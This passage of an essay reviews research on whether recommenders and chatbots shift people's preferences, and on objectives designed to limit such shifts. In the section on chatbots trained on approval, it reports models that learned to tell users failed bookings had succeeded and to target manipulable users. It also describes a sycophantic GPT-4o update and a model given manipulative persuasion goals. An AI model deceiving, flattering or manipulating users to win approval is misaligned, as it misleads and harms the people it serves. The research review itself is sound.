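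Participants saw their usual feeds for three days before the week-long intervention. In one experiment, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feeds of a random group, which reduced that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with people whose feeds it left alone. In the other, it added polarizing posts, and exposure rose by 23%. In total, 1,256 people finished.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In the survey after the experiment, people who had seen fewer polarizing posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years' rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments gave consistent results,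 as did short surveys shown inside the feeds. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Franklin and colleagues define preferences broadly enough to include liking a group of people, so this could be a small induced preference shift. It could also follow from a belief, since someone who sees fewer hostile posts may conclude that people in the other party are less hostile and so like them better. After the experiment ended, the researchers asked about warmth only once, the next day, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Anger and sadness, which had shifted by 4 to 5 points in the in-feed surveys, showed no significant change in the final survey.

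This trial also offers evidence on whether causing such a shift would increase engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarizing ones got no more than moderate political ones. A recommender that maximizes engagement might therefore spread hostility as a side effect of promoting political posts, but over a single week it would have gained little engagement from making people colder towards each other.

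### How much the small effects rule out

Here is what these experiments measured at each level:

| Change to the feed | What people saw or watched | Attitudes | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | Large change | No detectable change | Unclear, because the posts that remained may have been better ones |
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | Large change | No reported change | No separate test |
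| Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube | Large change, which the menu can explain | Small changes in a few groups | No test with equal menus |
| Fewer or more polarizing posts on X | Large change in one experiment, moderate in the other | Small change in warmth | Warmth may count as one; no detectable change in engagement |

The null results make it hard to believe that a slanted feed transforms most people's politics within weeks. Nyhan and colleagues point out that even a big change in the feed may alter only a small part of the political information a person gets. Political posts were only about 7% of what the median US Facebook user saw, and people also hear about politics from friends and television. On X, where the effect was detectable, the researchers had screened out people who saw little politics, and 32% of the posts that participants viewed were about politics or social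 issues.

However, a three-month trial could miss a slow change. Suppose a feed shifted people's hostility towards the other party by 0.005 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift would be 0.015, just below the 0.019 that the Facebook experiment could detect for this measure. After ten years at the same rate it would be 0.6, a very large change. There is no evidence that any such drift exists, and it would probably level off.

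The participants had also used these platforms for years, and the later experiment on X suggests that changing a feed may not undo the effects it has already had. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they warn that increasing it could have a larger effect. New users would be the best people to study, because researchers could measure their views before a feed has influenced them.

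### Did recommenders learn to make people predictable?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more predictable. People have often repeated this as a description of what social media companies' systems did. That description is accurate only if the systems get more clicks from predictable users, can make users more predictable, learned to do so in training, and did make real users more predictable.

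Researchers have shown that the first three can hold together in simulations designed to produce that result. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, set $\beta$ higher in one part of the circle to create an incentive to make users predictable. They write that the degree of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". None of the field experiments above measured it either. They tested the effects of changing a feed, and their main outcomes were attitudes, not predictability.

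When Liu and colleagues analyzed transcripts of the videos they had collected, they found that YouTube's recommendations did not become steadily more extreme, and that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. This is evidence against one way users could become more predictable, which is by becoming more extreme. However, it covers only one platform and the topics they studied, without personalization from a user's viewing history. They note that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so earlier versions may have behaved differently.

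More accurate click predictions also wouldn't establish whether a recommender had changed its users. Suppose it correctly predicts 60% of a user's choices in January and 75% in December. It may have changed the user, or it may have more data about someone who hasn't changed. It may also be showing a narrower range of items, which makes any choice easier to predict.

Internal data could separate these explanations. A platform would need to randomly assign new accounts to long-horizon or short-horizon recommenders for at least a year. Every few months, it would show everyone the same randomly drawn menus and record what they picked and what they passed over. For each group and period, it would train a new prediction model on the same number of choices per person. If these models became more accurate for the long-horizon group than for the short-horizon group, the long-horizon recommender would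 have made its users more predictable, since neither extra data nor a narrower menu could explain the difference.

To show that training caused this, outside researchers would also need records of what each version of the system maximized, over what period, and how its recommendations changed as it learned. They could then check whether it had begun to give up clicks early on in exchange for more predictable users later, as the simulated news feed did.

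Even then, greater predictability would not prove that people's preferences had shifted, since people also choose more reliably once they have learned what they like. The platform would have to check whether people had acquired new favorites or were choosing the same ones more consistently. Russell's claim is a plausible hypothesis about an incentive, but nobody has shown that it describes what deployed recommenders did to people.

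### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots provide better evidence of what training on approval produces. In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, played by another language model, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel bookings. The models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

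This is stronger evidence about training than the recommender simulations offer, because the models learned in ordinary language which users to mislead and how. But it shows that the models learned to get approval, not that they changed what anyone wants. The lie about the booking creates a false belief, and the user whose harmful habit is encouraged already had the habit. A model can get high ratings by telling people what they hope to hear, without shifting their preferences. As with the recommenders, the researchers' setup determined how the simulated users reacted.

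Something similar happened in a real product a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its usual tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy.

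The episode supports the idea that rewarding approval can produce flattery outside the laboratory, though OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the flattery can't be attributed to the ratings alone. It provides very little evidence about preferences, because the update was available for only a few days and OpenAI described the model's behavior but not any changes in its users.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

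In the longest of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 participants to four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. The chatbot affirmed one group's views, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. The fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbots to behave in these ways, so the study tests how flattery affects people, not whether a model would learn to flatter.

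Participants with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one ($d$ = 0.20, adjusted $p$ = 0.022). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The flattering-chatbot group also came closer to treating the chatbot and their friends and family as equal sources of personal advice, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

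Of these chatbot studies, this one comes closest to showing a change in the standard by which people judge their lives. In the first section's formula for satisfaction, $o$ seems to have stayed roughly the same while $R$ changed. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes people expect more understanding from everyone else. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the flattering one, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

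The result has other possible explanations, though. The researchers measured how much time people spent with others but not how those conversations went, and someone who has just been told they are right may be worse company. The comparison with the neutral chatbot alone can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversation raised it. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory, and the difference was small, at 0.19 points on a seven-point scale.

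Beliefs probably changed as well. In another of the studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then said what they would expect if they talked it over with someone close to them. Those who used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand ($d$ = 0.18). If the people close to them were as understanding as before, this was a new false belief, and correcting it might restore their wish to talk to those people. They also felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough ($d$ = 0.26), which may only mean that their wish to talk was satisfied for the time being.

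In the last study, 500 people tried all three styles, unlabeled and in random order, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited its objective advice. These choices show what people already like after a few minutes and are not evidence that their preferences shifted, but they help explain why training on approval would lead a chatbot to flatter. The emotional-support trials found something similar when they tracked people's choices between AI and human listeners, and there too it is hard to separate new beliefs from new tastes.

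### Chatbots that set out to persuade

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate influence in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view on a public policy, finance or health question from 0 to 100, then discussed it with the model. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other, they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards, which also favored one side.

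After the conversation, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, including with money. Overall, the model was able to change both beliefs and behavior. How often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict its success, so counting suspicious phrases in a transcript is a poor way to estimate a chatbot's influence on someone.

The participants were real people with something at stake, but the researchers had told the model what to aim for, so these results do not show that reward would lead a model to do the same. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change may result from good arguments as well as from manipulation. A person who moves money after a conversation may have changed only a belief, not a preference. Participants gave their final answers right after the conversation, too early to show that their preferences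 had changed permanently.

To test whether training a chatbot on users' ratings leads to lasting changes in users' preferences, researchers could train a copy of a chatbot on those ratings. They would then randomly assign new users to the original, the copy or no chatbot for several months, and run the tests of skill, belief and preference described earlier. If only users of the copy showed a lasting change in preference, the training on ratings would be the likely cause. Companies that try out updates on a random share of their users could already do most of this, and would mainly need to wait longer and ask different questions.

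## Choosing an objective that allows teaching and limits preference shifts

If such a trial found that training on ratings had shifted users' preferences, the developers would need to reward something else. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for agents that can change what people want. The objectives differ mainly in whose preferences count.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Influence it rewards | How it fails |
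|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Any shift that makes later moments more rewarding | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Any shift towards preferences that approve of what happened | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Whatever brings about what the person first wanted | It can lock in old preferences, or make people miserable for the sake of them |
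| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | Whatever serves those preferences | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | None | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person's right now, for one step | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait | It also rules out any lesson that takes time |
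| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Whatever serves that set | The designers have to choose it, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the agent could bring about | Influence that is no worse than inaction by any of them | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

Click-maximizing recommenders roughly optimize real-time reward, as in Bob's case. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to optimizing final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots learn to flatter people, sound authoritative or hide information.

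Initial reward also has problems, though it seems the obvious fix. If a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking, it will encourage them, even if he would soon have come to question them. In another example, adapted from Parfit's poet, Derek wants above all to write poetry, though it would not make him happy, and he hates it once he becomes a poet. An agent that serves his initial preferences keeps him writing anyway, which loses him 10 points per step under his new preferences.

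### Scoring the three plans

In the 50-round example, the agent could do nothing, teach for four rounds, or spend ten rounds persuading the person to adopt an easier goal. Which plan scores highest depends on whose preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Do nothing | Teach | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of each moment | 20 | 36.8 | 39.2 |
| Final | 20 | 36.8 | 39.2 |
| Initial | 20 | 36.8 | 0 |
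| Those of the first round, for that round only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The easier goal throughout | 0 | 0 | 39.2 |

Persuasion scores higher than teaching when judged by the person's preferences at each moment or by their final preferences, but teaching scores higher when judged by their initial preferences. If the person would have kept the original goal without the agent, natural shifts reward gives the same scores as initial reward. A myopic agent does nothing. Privileged reward favors teaching if the designers privilege the original goal, and persuasion if they privilege the easier one.

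Constrained real-time reward rules out persuasion, but whether it allows teaching depends on how the designers describe the person. If they treat skill as part of the physical situation, the agent is allowed to improve it. Teaching that works by correcting a belief may be forbidden, because Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in the state of mind that the agent has to leave alone.

### The no-worse-than-inaction rule

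ParetoUD is the objective that Carroll and colleagues designed to allow good influence without first defining it. It starts from a rule they call unambiguous desirability. A plan $\pi$ passes if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward measured by preferences $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Preferences are reachable if the agent could bring them about by some course of action, whether or not it intends to. ParetoUD accepts a passing plan unless another passing plan does better by one set of preferences and at least as well by all the others.

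In the 50-round example, the person could have either the original goal or the easier one. Suppose someone with the easier goal wouldn't care about successes at the original one. Teaching then passes, because it scores 36.8 against 20 by the original preferences and 0 against 0 by the shifted ones. Persuasion fails, because it scores 0 against 20 by the original preferences.

Now suppose the shifted person would dislike each success at the original goal by 0.5. By the shifted person's standard, teaching scores −0.5 × 36.8 = −18.4, while doing nothing scores −0.5 × 20 = −10. Teaching fails, even though the lesson and the person are the same and the person still wants to do what the lesson would help with.

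The rule is this cautious because it doesn't trade off one set of preferences against another. A dislike of 0.01 would block the lesson just as a dislike of 0.5 would, however much the original person would gain. The shifted person who dislikes the lesson also won't exist unless the agent changes the original person's preferences. A more persuasive agent could bring about more such shifts, so the rule permits it to do less. Limiting the agent's abilities may therefore make teaching acceptable again. With only nine rounds, the agent could not finish persuading anyone, so only the original preferences would be reachable, and teaching would pass with a score of 4 against 3.6.

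The rule can also be too permissive. Suppose the agent teaches for 4 rounds, helps with the original goal for 26, persuades for 10, and serves the easier goal for the last 10:

| Preferences that count | Do nothing | Teach, then persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0.8 × 26 = 20.8 |
| Shifted, disliking original successes by 0.5 | −10 | −10.4 + 9.8 = −0.6 |

This plan passes, though teaching alone does not. The agent makes the person good enough at their original goal to match what they would have achieved in all 50 rounds, then persuades them to give up that goal. The original person might well object, but these scores count successes and don't measure how the person's goal changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about being changed.

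Kanwal and Tran make the opposite criticism, that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction and that inaction always satisfies it. The second claim is too strong. Inaction always passes the no-worse-than-inaction rule, but ParetoUD rejects it whenever another plan is better by some preferences and worse by none. Teaching is such a plan when the person with shifted preferences is indifferent between it and inaction. If inaction is the only option left, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to build the system at all.

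### Removing the incentive instead

An agent with no reason to shift preferences may not need anyone to decide which shifts are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Preferences are their main example. The agent may affect delicate things, but it earns nothing by doing so, because its designers calculate its reward as if those things had followed their default course:

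$$U(a) = E[\text{reward if the agent does } a \text{ while } Z \text{ stays at } Z_{\bar a}]$$

$Z$ stands for the person's preferences, and $Z_{\bar a}$ for what they would have been if the agent had taken the default action $\bar a$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective has to plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

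In the 50-round example, an agent with this objective plans as if persuasion never worked. In its plan, after ten rounds of persuasion the person still pursues the original goal at a 40% success rate, which gives 0.4 × 40 = 16 points. That is worse than doing nothing, while teaching still earns 36.8. The agent also gains nothing by defending the original goal. By contrast, if the person were about to lose interest in that goal, an agent that maximizes initial reward could gain by persuading them to keep it, which is how lock-in starts.

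This permits teaching only if the designers leave skills and factual beliefs out of $Z$. They also need an estimate of the default course. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences usually drift, or holding preferences at their current values. They tried all three on the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

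Users' interests still changed, though, even with random recommendations, and accurate recommendations changed them faster by repeating the same topics. Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if its accidental effects are unlikely to be bad, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. Experiments alone can't measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

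Designers can instead penalize an agent for moving people away from a baseline, but the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With a fixed penalty of 5 for replacing the goal, persuasion scores 34.2 over 50 rounds, which is lower than teaching. Over 100 rounds, persuasion scores higher than teaching, 83.2 to 76.8, because the agent has more time to make up for the penalty.

The 2022 recommender simulation avoided this by adding two more scores to the objective, one under users' initial preferences and one under the preferences they would have had with a random feed. If both sets of preferences favor the original goal, teaching scores 36.8 under all three, for a total of 110.4, while persuasion's total stays at 39.2. A longer horizon widens the gap. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind this approach promising but object to defining natural change by random recommendations.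 They also object that such methods, including path-specific objectives, don't account for whether the user welcomes the change.

### Separate limits for beliefs and preferences

Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs and preferences as separate quantities, which lets them set different limits on each. Their agent estimates the person's well-being and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints. The table shows how these constraints apply to the 50-round example if the agent persuades without saying anything false.

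| Constraint | What it requires | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | Passes | May pass |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret by the person's final preferences | Passes | Passes, since the person likes the easier goal |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to a baseline | Passes if preferences don't change | Fails if the limit is strict enough |
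| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual error | Passes | Passes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the agent knows about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | Passes | May fail |

The limits on factual error and preference change do most of the work of separating teaching from persuasion:

$$E[\text{error}(b_{t+1})] \le \text{error}(b_t) \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

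Here $b$ is a belief that affects what the person wants, and $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the preferences expected with the agent and those expected under the baseline. $B$ limits the running total of this distance, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance at each step.

Suppose the robot arm lags by 0.5 seconds, but the operator believes it doesn't lag. A lesson raises their estimate to 0.4 seconds, so their error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds. They want the far tray as much as before, so $\Delta_t$ stays at zero. The lesson passes, and a much larger change in belief would also pass, as long as it was towards the truth.

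A partner that nudges the operator towards the near tray doesn't change that belief, so the rule about error would by itself allow the nudging. But suppose the operator's desire for the far tray falls from 1 to 0.2 in ten equal steps, then stays there for 40 more. The running total is 36.4, far above a budget of 5, and a limit of 0.2 at each step would stop the nudging after two steps. If the designers used only a limit that covered beliefs and preferences together, the lesson would also count against the partner.

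Instrumental goals complicate this. Kanwal and Tran classify them as one layer of preference, so telling the operator that the far tray is full could use up the budget by changing where they aim. In earlier research, they found that correcting students' inaccurate theories about learning changed the students' educational preferences. Their choice of baseline can help, since they suggest that in education it might be a human tutor rather than no intervention. A tutor would also have mentioned the full tray, so the operator's aim would change equally under the baseline and $\Delta_t$ would stay at zero.

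Kanwal and Tran also present $\delta_{\max}$ in the bounded influence formula as a limit on speed, but $\Delta_t$ measures the distance from the baseline rather than the change since the previous step. This may be an improvement, because a partner that moves someone's favorite spot by a centimeter per session could satisfy a speed limit forever, whereas a ten-centimeter limit on distance would stop it after ten sessions. A more serious problem is that the formula compares average preferences, so an agent equally likely to push someone left or right could shift them a long way without changing the average.

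Bounded influence is the only constraint that persuasion clearly violates, so most of the protection depends on $B$, $\delta_{\max}$ and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave all three for others to choose and have not tested the constraints on people. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences are part of the problem, as in addiction.

### Learning how people want to change

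Designers could set these limits for each person by learning that person's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell users which preferences it has inferred. A user who has watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether they reflect a real taste, and if not, the recommender could ignore them. Users could also say that something is a guilty pleasure, which they enjoy but wish they didn't.

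Meta-preferences would also close the gap in the no-worse-than-inaction rule. Suppose the person in the 50-round example says beforehand that being talked out of their goal would be as bad as losing five successes. The plan that teaches and then persuades would then score 15.8 by their original preferences, against 20 for doing nothing, so it would fail the rule, while the score for teaching alone would stay the same.

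The agent might still influence the meta-preferences themselves, as Alice's assistant did. It also has to predict how an action will change someone before it can ask permission, and such predictions have so far been tested mainly on simulated users. Even honest answers need interpretation, and Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a smoker's mild wish to want cigarettes less would not justify an agent hiding them.

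### Rewarding the ability to reach many goals

Some researchers avoid inferring preferences altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant increase people's control over their surroundings, whatever they want to use it for. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure this control, called empowerment, as

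$$I(a_H; s^+ \mid s)$$

This is the mutual information between the person's action $a_H$ and a later situation $s^+$, which measures how much knowing the action helps predict that situation.

Suppose an operator aims for each of two trays half the time. If they hit the intended tray 60% of the time and the other tray otherwise, their empowerment is 0.03 bits. At 80% it is 0.28 bits, and at 98% it is 0.86 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options. A partner rewarded for the operator's empowerment therefore earns more by teaching them to hit the intended tray more often. If the partner instead ignores the operator and always steers to the near tray, empowerment falls to zero.

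Persuading the operator to aim only for the near tray also reduces empowerment to zero, because their action no longer varies. But any firm preference has the same effect. An operator who has always wanted the far tray scores zero however well they steer, so in this simplified case the agent gains nothing by teaching them. It could gain by getting them interested in both trays, which would be a preference shift. The problem arises because Myers and colleagues calculate empowerment from what people actually do. The older definition uses the most control a person could have, which avoids the problem but is harder to compute.

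They also prove a link between empowerment and reward. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is total empowerment, $\beta$ is how reliably the person pursues their goals, and $J$ is their average reward over many possible goals. The proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and that every situation can be reached. So the result is about the average goal, while a particular person may want something that narrows their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer places to go on vacation. They don't want an assistant to discourage it.

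In one kitchen layout of *Overcooked*, their assistant helped a simulated cook score 91.3, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random and 39.2 for one that tried to infer the cook's reward. They did not test their assistant on real people.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trained a coding assistant to complete only the text that another model could easily predict, then stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

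The training required no user ratings, so the model had no chance to learn to win approval. But Ellis and colleagues measured how people experienced the assistants, not what people learned. Programmers who never write the predictable parts could become worse at writing them, like the students who did worse once their chatbot was gone.

Empowerment can also stay high while someone's values change. In the development-project example from Sharma and colleagues, the person can still submit any comment they like, but the comment no longer reflects their own values. A measure of how many outcomes they could bring about would not detect this change.

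Empowering one person may also reduce other people's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to empower one user. In 27–96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions, a bystander had less control over what happened to them than with a reference assistant. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes rewarding a fair combination of power across people and over time. This requires a model of how people behave given their goals, so it brings back some of the modeling that empowerment was meant to avoid.

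If the aim is to teach, rewarding skill directly is simpler. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone-racing coach whose reward is the learner's improvement. In a simulator study of 33 people, the coach reduced lap times and failures more than other AI coaches did. This reward gives the coach no direct reason to replace the learner's goal with an easier one, as long as the skill measure stays the same. However, the reward doesn't prevent side effects, such as a learner coming to care about lap times more than they wanted to.

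### A checklist for a deployed partner

None of these objectives is safe enough on its own, so developers also need to check how the partner affects people. Researchers have tried some of the necessary steps with real people, but not all of them together.

| Step | What to write down before launch | Tried on real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the success measure to goals recorded at the start | What each person wants, why, and what counts as success | Partly. The emotional-support trials recorded people's initial choices but did not train the AI on them |
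| Choose a baseline | No partner, a human tutor or the existing product | Yes, as comparison conditions in experiments |
| Keep an untreated group | Who goes without the partner, chosen at random | Yes, in the mathematics experiment and the three-week study of flattery |
| Schedule withdrawal tests | When to test skill and preference with the partner off | Yes for skill, including by Srivastava and colleagues. For preferences, the closest is switching off X's algorithm |
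| Set a limit on preference change | The largest acceptable difference from the baseline | No. Researchers have tested related penalties and path-specific objectives in simulations |
| Decide what stops deployment | The results that would end it, and who decides | Not for preference shifts. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update only after releasing it |

Developers can run cheaper tests before involving users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes simulated students who ask for guidance but not the answer. An assistant scores well if it gives useful help without giving the answer. This can identify an assistant that won't teach when asked, but it can't show whether real students learn.

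Tying success to recorded goals also risks the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues simulated. In their model, people use an assistant more when its record matches what they currently want, so locked-in users can keep relying on it heavily. The researchers call this a trust trap, and it is a good reason not to count continued use as success. Users should also be able to revise their recorded goals without the partner's help.

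Evaluators should be able to measure whether preference change stays within the limit. For example, developers might require that the share of people who abandon a recorded final goal, even after hearing the relevant facts, be at most five percentage points higher than in the untreated group.

A small trial can't establish that a partner meets this limit. Suppose 20% of people abandon the goal in both groups. With 50 people in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, so the trial couldn't rule out a large harmful effect. A trial needs about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point difference. Developers with fewer users could follow them for longer or measure preferences more precisely, but they shouldn't treat a lack of significant change as proof that the partner meets the limit.

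The stopping rule should therefore require evidence that the effect is below the limit, and deployment should stay small until that evidence exists. The rule should also end deployment if people who have used the partner perform worse without it than people who never had it, or if many users object once they learn how it changed them. Someone who doesn't profit from the partner should have the authority to switch it off.
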